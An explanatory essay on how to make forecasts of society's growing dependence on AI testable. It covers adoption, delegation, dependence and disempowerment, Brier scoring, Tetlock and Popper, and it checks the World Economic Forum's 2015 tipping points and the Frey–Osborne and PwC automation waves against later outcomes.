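# Testing staged forecasts of society's gradual dependence on AI

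## What a staged forecast of dependence on AI says, and how one can be tested

A staged forecast predicts that a change will pass through named phases in a stated order. Forecasts of society's dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) often predict that people and organisations will first use AI systems, then hand tasks and decisions over to them, and eventually be unable to do without them. Some forecasters add a final phase in which people lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under. If the early phases do lead to the later ones, governments and companies can treat them as a warning while it is still easy to change how they use AI. Otherwise, the early phases show only that the technology is popular. Testing whether they lead to the later ones requires a forecast that evidence could count against.

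An early claim about dependence on machines shows how a forecast can lack that property. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler described machinery as a new kingdom of life that humans were improving every day, and he expected humans to end up in the position of horses and dogs, treated kindly but no longer in charge. He wrote that machines were gaining ground day by day, that more and more people were spending their lives tending them, and that "the upshot is simply a question of time."

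The letter is playful (Butler considers the marriage prospects of steam engines), and it would be unfair to read it as a scientific paper. But no observation could refute its central claim. Butler gave no date, so the claim survives every year in which humans remain in charge. He also gave no measure of "gaining ground". He counts the huge engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* as progress for the machines, but also the small pocket watch, which he presents as a more developed descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century.

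Butler's test of whether servitude has begun has a similar defect. He proposes destroying every machine, and says that if people call this impossible, that proves they are already slaves. But people might also refuse because they like what machines do for them, and the test can't distinguish that preference from a real inability to live without machines. Butler was still right to ask whether people could give machines up, because that is central to dependence, but the answer has to be measured.

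### Adoption, delegation, dependence and disempowerment

Much confusion about reliance on AI comes from treating four different conditions as one. Adoption is the share of people, firms or working hours that use AI at all. In a hospital that buys AI software to read chest scans, it could be the share of scans for which the radiologist consults the software. Delegation means letting AI carry out a task or make a decision without step-by-step human direction. The hospital delegates when the software clears scans it classes as normal without a radiologist looking at them.

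People or institutions are dependent on AI if removing it would leave them worse off than before they adopted it, or unable to function. Suppose that the radiology department read 100 scans a day before it bought the software and reads 150 with it. If the software fails and the department goes back to 100, it has lost a benefit but is not dependent. If it manages only 70, because radiologists have left or are out of practice, it is dependent. It is also dependent if it still manages 100 scans but local doctors, used to quick results, now send 150. The queue then grows by 50 scans a day, and patients wait longer than they did before the purchase. A test of the radiologists' skill would not detect this kind of dependence, because they have lost no skill.

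Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to steer the institutions they live under. In the hospital, it might mean that managers and the health ministry want to change how the software ranks urgent patients but cannot, because nobody on staff can still judge the ranking and there is no other supplier.

A rise in one of these conditions does not show that the next has risen. If a hospital runs the software on every scan as a second opinion while a radiologist still decides each case, adoption is complete but nothing is delegated. Another hospital can let the software clear half its scans without depending on it, if it keeps enough radiologists and has them read scans unassisted for several weeks a year. Hospitals can also be dependent without losing control. They all depend on mains electricity, but their managers still run them and can install generators and complain to a regulator.

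Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw the same distinctions at the scale of a civilisation. They describe a path in which AI systems take over consequential authority, human agency erodes, realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and humanity is permanently disempowered. They argue that each step requires its own evidence. Delegation alone does not show that people have been permanently disempowered, since they may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Because the endpoint is permanent and concerns humanity as a whole, observations from a single hospital could not establish it. The thesis of gradual disempowerment holds that people could lose influence over their institutions little by little, without a sudden takeover. It needs evidence for the later steps as well as the early ones.

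Delegation to AI has become dependence when people can no longer reverse it in practice. A hospital's contract may let it switch off its AI software at any time, but that right is of little use if the hospital has stopped training radiologists or cannot pay for a period of slower service. Dependence also varies with how long a reversal would take. A department that can recall experienced staff within a week is less dependent than one that must train new staff for years. Statistics on how many hospitals use AI don't measure whether those hospitals could stop using it, or how quickly. The direct evidence comes from withdrawal tests, which measure how well people or organisations perform after they lose access to AI they had been using.

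### The parts of a testable stage

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), warns of enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for mental work they once did themselves. The chapter describes this risk adequately but does not predict when it will occur. A testable prediction would have to specify which people, which tasks, how much dependence and by when. A stage that evidence can test has six parts, which the table fills in for the hospital example with illustrative numbers.

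| Part | What the forecaster must state | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A quantity that someone measures repeatedly | Cancers that radiologists miss when they read a test set of scans without AI |
| Threshold | The value at which the stage counts as reached | At least 10% more misses than in the same department before adoption, in at least half of departments |
| Date | The last day on which the threshold can count | 31 December 2030 |
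| Source of the data | Who measures the indicator and publishes it | A yearly audit by the national lung-screening programme |
| Place in the order | What must come before | The software has cleared a quarter of the department's scans unaided for two years |
| Refuting result | What would show that the forecast was wrong | On the date, fewer than half of the departments that delegated show the loss |

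Together, these details turn the vague sentence into a forecast about departments where software has cleared a quarter of chest scans unaided for two years. By 31 December 2030, in at least half of these departments, radiologists reading without the software will miss at least 10% more cancers than their department missed before adopting it, according to the screening programme's yearly audit. This forecast is narrower than the original sentence, but the audit can show it to be false.

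Writing the forecast precisely also exposes practical problems. The audit needs results from before adoption, because without them a hospital can't show that its radiologists have got worse. The test sets must be equally difficult from year to year. The audit should also include departments that never bought the software. If their radiologists also miss 10% more cancers, the cause is probably something else, such as budget cuts, and the results don't support the claim that delegation leads to dependence. If hardly any departments let software clear scans on its own by 2030, the claim about lost skill hasn't been tested, although a separate forecast that delegation would be common by then has failed.

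A forecast's resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it came true. They prevent the forecaster from waiting for the results and then picking the more favourable source, such as a software vendor's survey instead of an audit.

### Scoring the forecast, and beating a simple baseline

Most careful forecasters would give the hospital claim a probability rather than call it certain. A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Judging such forecasts therefore requires a number of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives.

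Calibration is not enough by itself. If 30% of all thresholds are eventually reached, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody which ones to expect. The Brier score measures the accuracy of the individual probabilities. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over *N* forecasts:

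Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose that a forecaster gives 90% to an adoption threshold, which hospitals then reach, and 70% to a dependence threshold, which they do not:

- Adoption: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Dependence: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The average is 0.25. Somebody who answered 50% to both questions would have had the same score.

The score means little until it is compared with that of a simple rule such as "the trend continues". Suppose that the share of scans read with AI has been rising steadily for years, while no audit has yet found a loss of skill. A person who extended both trends might give 90% to the adoption threshold and 20% to the dependence threshold. Her score is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025, ten times better than the staged forecaster's. Both forecasters were right about adoption, so that success is no evidence for the theory of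 stages. The theory gains support only when it correctly predicts a departure from the trend, such as a loss of skill that nobody has yet observed.

This standard is harder to meet than it may seem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions of political and economic events and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In a review titled *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and on average 12 years of experience, but they barely did better than a rule that gave every outcome a 33% chance. Simple algorithms that extrapolated from the recent past beat the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a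 wide margin.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions were hard and the answer options narrow, which makes random guessing look better than it should. Collins accepts this, but he thinks the proper baseline is extrapolation, and the experts still did badly compared with that. They did do better than a group of undergraduates, so their knowledge helped somewhat.

Tetlock's work also gives a reason to be wary of forecasts made in stages. He asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them assign probabilities to detailed scenarios that combined events such as election results, a referendum and an economic downturn. Probabilities for a complete set of outcomes should add up to 1. The experts' did for the plain question, but Collins reports that they added up to 1.58 on average for the branching scenarios. People evidently overestimate the likelihood of stories with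 several plausible steps, and a four-stage forecast is such a story. If each stage has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is only 41%.

Four stages also produce only four outcomes, too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Forecasters can get more outcomes by asking the same question about many hospitals, professions or countries, but if the hospitals all use the same software, their outcomes are not independent and each one adds less evidence.

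### Popper's objection to historical prophecy

Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, denied that anyone could predict the course of history scientifically. He called the contrary belief historicism, and better scoring would not have satisfied him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his argument starts by distinguishing a conditional prediction ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from an unconditional prophecy ("Y will take place"). The natural sciences mostly produce conditional predictions. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because they know the solar system's present state and because the system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, which modern society is not.

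Popper added that prophets of history confuse trends with laws. A law holds universally, whereas a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Hospital use of AI, for example, might rise for ten years and then fall after a single court ruling on liability. Finally, he argued that discoveries shape history and nobody can know today what people will only discover later, so nobody can scientifically predict the part of the future that depends on discoveries. This argument applies strongly to forecasts about AI, because what hospitals delegate in 2035 will depend on what software can do by then. Research could also reduce dependence, for instance by finding a cheap way to maintain radiologists' skills.

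The objection still allows conditional predictions. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, quotes a 1957 preface in which Popper accepts that social theories can be tested by predicting what will happen "under certain conditions". "Hospitals will come to depend on AI" is a prophecy in Popper's sense, but it can be replaced with a conditional prediction: "Where software clears a quarter of scans unaided for two years, radiologists' own reading will get worse." This can be tested in the hospitals that delegate early, whatever happens elsewhere. The forecast's date is less reliable than the conditional prediction because it depends on how quickly hospitals reach the condition.

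Popper argued that no one can derive the future from scientific laws, but some forecasts can still be better than others. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance doesn't claim to have derived it from such laws. Tetlock's results suggest that extending a trend was often the best method available over the periods he studied. Trends are therefore useful as baselines, but they are not reliable guarantees, particularly over decades.

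The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to Popper. Hudelson replied that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that a single failed prediction seldom refutes a theory, even in physics. Astronomers found Neptune where Newton's theory implied it should be. Had they not found it, Lakatos said, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an unseen belt of asteroids and kept the theory. Someone who believes a forecast of dependence on AI could likewise explain its failure by saying that the audit used the wrong scans or that the hospitals were untypical. Resolution criteria can't prevent such excuses, but they do require the forecaster to decide before the result which ones would be acceptable.

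### "Right, but off on timing"

Tetlock recorded what experts said when their predictions failed. Many said they had nearly been right, but Collins notes that almost nobody extended the same allowance to other people whose predictions had failed. Others said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to be safe than sorry. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defences, the weaker forecasters still scored lower. A summary of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory, a publisher of investment research, lists bad luck, close calls, and the defence that matters most for staged forecasts, which is that the forecast was right but the timing was off.

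The experts who did worst were those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to every subject. Foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas, forecast better. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%. Some hedgehogs argued that the questions covered too short a period, and that the world's long-run direction was clear even if particular events were hard to date. Collins answers that the hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could have been right about the long run. More time may not help either. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports that accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

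Staged forecasts are unusually easy to defend by saying that only the timing was wrong, because their main content is an order of events, and a late stage doesn't change the order. The early stages are also the ones that an ordinary trend would predict, so a forecaster whose claim about dependence fails can usually point to a correct one about adoption and say that the rest will follow. If she gave no final date, she can keep saying so indefinitely. Butler used the same defence in advance when he called the outcome a "question of time".

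Forecasters are sometimes right to say that an event they predicted is merely late. A person who predicted that hospitals would cross a threshold in 2030 and saw them cross it in 2031 understood more than a person who thought it would never happen. Forecasters can account for lateness by stating probabilities for several dates in advance. Suppose a believer gives the hospital threshold a 20% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by 2030 and 80% by 2035, while a sceptic gives 5% for each date. If hospitals cross the threshold in 2031, the believer's Brier score over the three dates, where lower is better, is 0.11 and the sceptic's is 0.30. If they have not crossed it by the end of 2035, the believer scores 0.31 and the sceptic almost zero.

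*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* also proposes a way to arrange such contests, in which rival schools of thought negotiate the bets together, stake their reputations on them, and keep scorecards that give each side a reason to honour the result. In the hospital example, the believer and the sceptic would have to agree on the audit, the 10% threshold and the three dates before the first results came in.

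## The World Economic Forum's 2015 thresholds for 2025

In September 2015 the World Economic Forum published *Deep Shift*, which lists 21 technological changes with a threshold and an expected year for each. Most of those years have now passed, so *Deep Shift* is much easier to check than Butler's letter, but it does not say who would measure whether the world had reached each threshold.

The list has two of the parts that a testable stage needs, a threshold and a date, so it shows how useful those two are without the rest. It is not a full staged forecast, because it places the 21 changes on a timeline from 2018 to 2027 without claiming that any of them had to come before another.

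### How the survey was made

The report was produced by the Forum's Global Agenda Council on the Future of Software and Society, whose 18 members came mostly from technology companies, universities and investment firms. The council wanted to raise awareness of the coming changes. One member said in the Tuck Center for Digital Strategies' *Deep Shift* (2015) that most people, and many business and government leaders, were neither aware of these changes nor prepared for them. The council drew its 21 "tipping points" from several months of its own discussions.

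The World Economic Forum defined a tipping point as the moment when a technological shift reaches mainstream society. Thirteen of the items fit that definition because they set a share or a quantity, such as 90% of the population using smartphones. The other eight do not fit because they are first occurrences, such as the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver, which can happen long before a technology is in mainstream use.

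In March 2015 the council surveyed executives and experts from the information and communications technology sector about the list, and 816 of them replied. For each item, they chose when they thought it would happen, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never".

The council summarised the answers in two ways. It calculated the average expected year, excluding respondents who answered "never", and it presented the share who expected the change within ten years as the share expecting it by 2025. Driverless cars have an average year of 2026, even though 78.2% of respondents expected them by 2025, because a minority of very late answers makes the average later.

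Respondents picked a date for each change but didn't have to say how sure they were, so the share who picked a date by 2025 is not a probability. If all 816 had thought a change 55% likely by 2025, each would probably have picked a date within ten years, and the share would have been 100%. If they had all thought it 45% likely, they would probably have picked later dates, and the share would have been zero.

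Press coverage blurred the difference between expecting each change and expecting all of them. Quartz's *Survey* reported that the respondents as a group believed that in ten years readers might well take a call on an implanted phone about a blockchain tax audit while a self-driving car took them to a robot-run pharmacy. Between 73% and 87% of respondents expected each of those four changes, but if no respondent doubted more than one, only about 20% expected all four.

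### Seven predictions and their outcomes

The table covers four predictions about AI and automated machines, plus three about digital technology in general for comparison. The verdicts are as of 31 December 2025, the latest date that "by 2025" could mean.

| Tipping point | Average expected year | Share expecting it by 2025 | Share answering "never" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 2021 | 86.5% | 3.2% | Undecidable |
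| Driverless cars equal to 10% of all cars on US roads | 2026 | 78.2% | 1% | Missed |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 2025 | 75.4% | 5.1% | Undecidable |
| First AI machine on a corporate board of directors | 2026 | 45.2% | 30.5% | Reached |
| 80% of people with a digital presence on the internet | 2023 | 84.4% | 3.6% | Undecidable |
| 90% of the population using smartphones | 2023 | 80.7% | 6.4% | Undecidable |
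| More trips worldwide by car sharing than in private cars | 2025 | 67.2% | 12.4% | Missed |

Driverless cars had the fewest respondents answering "never" of all 21 items, but they did not arrive on time. The AI board member did, although that item had the most "never" answers.

### Driverless cars: short by a factor of thousands

Checking this prediction requires a count of all cars and a count of driverless ones, and the first depends on what "cars" means. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *Table MV-1* lists 96.9 million registered automobiles in 2023 and counts trucks separately. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) gives 289 million cars and light trucks, and FHWA's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026) gives 298 million motor vehicles of every kind in 2024. Ten per cent is therefore between 9.7 million and 29.8 million vehicles.

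The best count of driverless cars comes from safety recalls. In late 2025 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and it had to report how many vehicles were affected. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 vehicles capable of driverless operation, about 0.003% of registered automobiles. Even counting only automobiles, the narrowest definition of a car, the threshold required more than 3,000 times as many. Other companies are developing robotaxis too, but Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, calls Waymo the clear leader in the US, so their fleets could not make up the difference.

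The prediction will not come true by 2026, the average expected year, either. A second recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive themselves on freeways, and Stumpf puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October 2026. If Waymo carries out its reported plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, it will have about 0.02% of the country's automobiles.

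A taxi on the road all day arguably counts for more than a car parked outside a house. Measures of use allow for this, whether they count miles or, as a more recent expert panel does, driverless rides. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter. That is 200 million a year, or 0.006% of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drove in 2024. This share is several times larger than Waymo's share of all registered vehicles, but it would have to grow about 1,650-fold to reach the forecast's 10%.

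The verdict is safe only because the number of driverless cars fell so far short of the threshold. Had there been 15 million on the road, they would have made up 15% of automobiles but 5% of all motor vehicles, and the council's wording leaves unclear which percentage applies.

The car-sharing prediction also failed, although the evidence is less direct because it covers one country. The council counted Uber and Lyft as car sharing. FHWA reports that private vehicles account for 87% of the trips people make in the US, while buses, taxis and ride-sharing services together account for another 3%. The world could have reached the threshold only if people in other countries took enough more shared trips than private ones to outweigh the American figures, which is very unlikely.

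### An AI on the board

The council asked about "the first AI machine on a corporate board of directors" without saying what a machine must do there. On a loose reading, this had happened before the survey began. Kole (2024) recounts in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* that the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an AI called Vital a place on its board in 2014 and presented it as a decision-maker. Respondents who accepted Vital as a board member could have answered "it has already happened", yet nearly a third of all respondents answered "never". Some may not have heard of Vital, and others probably had a stricter idea of what board membership involves.

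Later cases show that the phrase can mean several things. In February 2024 International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi's largest listed company, added an AI named Aiden Insight to its board. Kole calls it a board member, but Fortune (2024) reported that it would attend meetings as an observer without a vote. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* describes an AI that advises the board of an Australian property institute. In its stronger example, Kazakhstan appointed an AI in 2025 to the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, as an independent member with voting rights.

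That appointment meets even a fairly strict reading, so the verdict is "reached". Someone could object that a state fund is not an ordinary corporation, or that an AI's vote counts only if company law recognises the AI as a director. The month of the appointment could also change the verdict if "within ten years" meant by March 2025, ten years after the survey.

Even an undisputed board seat for an AI would show very little about reliance on AI. A single company can appoint the first AI director for publicity, and the other directors can ignore its vote. Finding out whether boards delegate decisions to AI would require counting how often they adopt its recommendations without examining them.

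### Four predictions that nobody can settle

**Corporate audits.** An audit is an outside accountant's examination of a company's accounts that ends in a signed opinion. The council did not say when an audit counts as performed by AI. Suppose accountants carry out 100 audits, each with ten tasks of equal size, and AI does three of the tasks in every audit. AI has performed 30% of the work if we count tasks, so the prediction has come true. The figure is zero if we count only audits that AI completed alone, and 100% if we count every audit in which AI played any part.

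The council did not name anyone who collects any of these figures. A survey of how many accounting firms use AI would not replace them, because it would measure adoption, whereas the word "performed" suggests that the work is delegated to AI.

A **robotic pharmacist** could be a machine that picks tablets off a shelf and packs them, or one that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations and advises patients, which is the part of the job that requires a pharmacist's training. The council's page on this item does not define the term, and its example is Baxter, a factory robot that sorts parts into piles.

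**Digital presence.** The council wrote that ten years earlier a digital presence had meant a mobile number, an email address and perhaps a personal website. By 2015, it said, people understood the term to mean their interactions and traces across many online platforms. A farmer who owns a basic phone and never goes online meets part of the older description but not the newer one, and the council did not specify which applied to its 80% threshold.

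**Smartphones.** The phrase "the population" is ambiguous. Some of the council's supporting figures cover the whole world, including a projection that smartphone subscribers would equal 59% of the world's people by 2019. But the council also described Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as the countries closest to the tipping point, with nearly 90% of adults already using smartphones in March 2015. If the threshold applies to individual countries, a few rich ones could meet it almost at once. A worldwide threshold would require at least nine in ten of the world's people, counting small children, to use a smartphone.

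### Scoring the shares as if they were probabilities

With that liberty taken, the Brier score averages three squared gaps, one for each decidable item:

- Driverless cars: (0.782 − 0)² = 0.612
- Car sharing: (0.672 − 0)² = 0.452
- AI on a board: (0.452 − 1)² = 0.300

The average score is 0.45, worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have given. Counting the disputed board seat as a miss makes the average 0.42, and leaving it out makes it 0.53, both still worse than 0.25.

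This is weak evidence that the respondents forecast badly, because there are only three outcomes and both failures on cars could have the same cause. One item can also dominate the score. A sceptic who gave each of the three changes a 10% chance would have scored 0.28, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, because her squared error on the board seat alone would have been 0.81.

Using shares as probabilities is also unfair to the respondents. In the example where all of them think a change is 55% likely, the share is 100%, and if the change doesn't happen, the group scores 1, the worst possible score. Each respondent's forecast would have scored only 0.30.

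The four undecidable items affect the result more than any of this. If all four count as reached, the average over the seven items is 0.21 and the survey does better than the constant 50%; if all four count as missed, the average is 0.58 and it does worse. People who agree on all the facts could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the survey from the same seven predictions.

### A threshold needs someone to measure it

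The Forum presented the answers as evidence about the future, although the council might reply that it wanted to prepare people for change and never meant anyone to grade its list. In its press release, the World Economic Forum (2015) quoted one of its directors, Derek O'Halloran, who said the results indicated that "we are just at the beginning of a fundamental shift in society." Figures such as "30% of corporate audits" make such a claim look precise, but nobody can check the 30% until someone defines what to count and then counts it.

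The World Economic Forum could have made its audit prediction more precise in 2015 by specifying how to measure it. For example, a national audit regulator could inspect a random sample of 200 company audits each year and record which planned procedures software completed without an accountant repeating them. The prediction would then be that software completes at least 30% of the procedures in the 2025 sample.

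Such a measurement costs money, and someone has to start it years before the forecast falls due. Forecasters are therefore tempted to use figures that already exist, such as the number of firms that have bought AI software. Those figures are cheap and often reliable, but most measure adoption rather than delegation or dependence. A forecaster who predicts either of those may first have to persuade a regulator or research institute to begin collecting the data.

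## Forecasts of automation in waves: Frey and Osborne, and PwC

Unlike the World Economic Forum's list, two well-known forecasts of automation predict changes in a particular order. In 2013 Oxford University researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers would take over jobs in two waves, and in 2018 the accounting and consulting firm PwC predicted three. Both forecasts concern an extreme form of delegation, in which machines take over most or all of a job, and neither measures dependence. But the predicted order is useful for testing, because a forecaster can't excuse a wrong order by saying that events are late.

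### How 70 labels became 47% of American jobs

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. They kept 702 occupations, which covered 138 million jobs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They labelled an occupation 1 if, given enough data, state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise.

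To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, they needed features that O*NET measured for every job. They chose nine, based on three bottlenecks that they thought engineers had yet to overcome:

- Perception and manipulation, such as recognising and handling irregular objects in a cluttered room. The features are finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence, the ability to produce ideas that are both new and valuable. The features are originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
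- Social intelligence, which people need in order to negotiate, persuade and care for others. The features are social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It gave each occupation a score *f*, which was high if the occupation's nine features resembled those of the jobs labelled 1, and converted the score into a probability:

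P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability was above 70% and low risk if it was below 30%. High-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers, medium-risk ones 19% and low-risk ones 33%. The famous 47% figure therefore depends on where they set the high-risk cut-off.

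To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, so the experts had evidently labelled the jobs consistently. But the check tested only whether the classifier matched the experts' opinions, not whether those opinions about what machines would do were right.

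### Two waves and a plateau

Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the most automatable jobs going first. The first wave would replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office and administrative staff, and production workers. Progress would then slow to a "technological plateau" while engineers gradually solved the problems of perception and manipulation that make repair and maintenance work hard to automate. A second wave would reach managers, teachers, artists, engineers and scientists only when computers could do work that requires creative and social intelligence. Low-paid workers with less education would be affected before well-paid graduates.

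The dates are much looser. The high-risk jobs are potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which means by 2023, by 2033 or possibly later. The second wave has no date. The closest thing to a firm deadline is the prediction that occupations involving complex perception, creativity or social intelligence were unlikely to be automated within the next decade or two.

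### PwC's three waves

PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?* (2018) gives each wave an end date and a cumulative share of existing jobs at high risk of automation, which again means a probability of at least 70%.

| Wave | Period | Work affected | Average of 29 countries | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | To early 2020s | Simple calculation and analysis of structured data, as in finance | 3% | 5% | 2% |
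| Augmentation | To late 2020s | Clerical work, exchange of information, moving objects in warehouses | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomy | To mid-2030s | Driving, construction and other physical work in changing surroundings | 30% | 38% | 30% |

Finance has the highest share of jobs at risk in the first wave, at 8%, but by the mid-2030s transport has the highest, at 52%.

PwC took its initial labels from Frey and Osborne, so the two forecasts are not independent. It then followed the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who had used a survey of individual workers' tasks instead of giving each occupation a single probability. Their method had reduced the estimated share of jobs at high risk to about 10%. PwC refined the method, applied it to more than 200,000 workers and arrived at 38% for the US. The estimates evidently depend a great deal on the choice of data and method, even when the experts'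 labels stay the same.

Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, object to estimates based on the fraction of a job's tasks that machines can do. Lamplighters lost their jobs because cities installed electric lights and later controlled them from substations, although no machine ever did their tasks of carrying a ladder to each gas lamp and climbing it. A forecaster who counted automatable tasks would have judged their jobs safe. The objection is sound, but it makes automation harder to predict, because forecasters who accept it have to guess how people will redesign the work.

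PwC derived its dates from simulated scenarios and an economic model, and warned against treating them as precise. Its most distinctive prediction is that automation could affect a larger share of women than men at first, and a larger share of men later. According to PwC's press release, automation could affect 23% of female workers and 16% of male workers by the late 2020s, because more women do clerical work. By the mid-2030s, once machines can drive and do other manual work, it could affect 26% of women and 34% of men. Extending a trend would not predict this reversal, so observing it would be good evidence for the theory of waves.

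### Did the stages arrive in the right order?

Forecasting the order of the waves correctly is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three waves can arrive in six orders, so a random guess would be right one time in six. With two waves, it would be right half the time.

Neither forecast anticipated how early computers would become good at graduates' work. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. Frey and Osborne report that by 2023 one model had scored around the top 10% of test takers in a simulated bar exam, and programmers with an AI assistant had finished a coding task 56% faster than a control group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) cite a later test in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals on economically valuable tasks nearly half the time. By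 contrast, people still do almost all the driving, as the small size of Waymo's fleet shows.

This counts against the order Frey and Osborne proposed. They put drivers in the first wave and rated journalists, scientists and software engineers as low risk. PwC did better on driving, which it put last. But it estimated that only 11% of university graduates' jobs would be at high risk even by the mid-2030s, compared with 44% for people with little education. It also put professionals and senior managers at the lowest risk in all three waves. However, it expected machines to take over repeatable programming tasks during the 2020s.

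A defender of the forecasts could answer that a language model's ability to draft an article does not automate the journalist's whole job. Frey and Osborne labelled an occupation automatable only if machines could do every task in it, and neither journalism nor truck driving has clearly met that standard. Neither forecast specified whether a stage begins when AI can do a substantial part of the work or when an occupation no longer needs people. The predicted order was wrong by the first measure and remains undecided by the second.

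The 2013 paper also contains conflicting statements about software engineers. The classifier put them at low risk, but an earlier passage suggests that their work "may soon largely be computerisable". A reader could cite one or the other as a successful prediction, whether or not the work was automated.

### What Frey and Osborne changed in 2023

Ten years after their original forecast, Frey and Osborne conceded that AI had weakened all three bottlenecks to some extent, but maintained that these bottlenecks still limited automation.

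Frey and Osborne changed their view most on social intelligence. They now think that AI could replace people in many virtual settings, and that any task people can do remotely is potentially automatable. Walmart, for example, already uses AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers, although negotiation was one of the nine features they had expected to protect jobs from automation. Work that depends on meeting in person and on long relationships remains protected. Amazon, for example, assigns human account managers to its leading brands and uses AI for smaller contracts.

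Frey and Osborne accept that AI can recombine existing ideas well enough to write another Batman plot, but doubt that it can make conceptual leaps. Their example is Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a porcelain urinal that he presented as art. They argue that an algorithm could not have arrived at it from any collection of impressionist paintings, and that nobody would have known what prompt to write.

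Frey and Osborne revised their views on perception and manipulation least, but they added a reason that helps explain why language models advanced before driverless cars. Companies can release a chatbot that makes frequent mistakes because a person can correct an essay with invented references, but they can't release a car that makes frequent mistakes because nobody can reverse a fatal crash. On this account, the order of automation depends partly on how much harm an error does, which was not among the classifier's nine features.

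These revisions are reasonable, but they change the forecast. They narrow "social intelligence" to in-person contact and "creative intelligence" to radical originality. The old probabilities were based on the broader definitions, so the 47% no longer follows from what Frey and Osborne believe. The narrower bottlenecks amount to a new forecast, made in 2023, which needs its own score.

The new forecast also has a weakness, because Frey and Osborne expect the bottlenecks to persist "in the absence of major breakthroughs" without saying what would count as one. They also suggested that language models might already be near their upper limit, because training data was running short and hallucinations (fabricated facts and references) would persist. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that AI scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. Without a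 definition of a major breakthrough, we can't tell whether one caused this rise or whether the limit was further off than Frey and Osborne thought.

### "At risk" does not mean "will be lost"

*The Future of Employment* states, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." Its 47% figure is therefore not a forecast of unemployment, though many readers took it as one.

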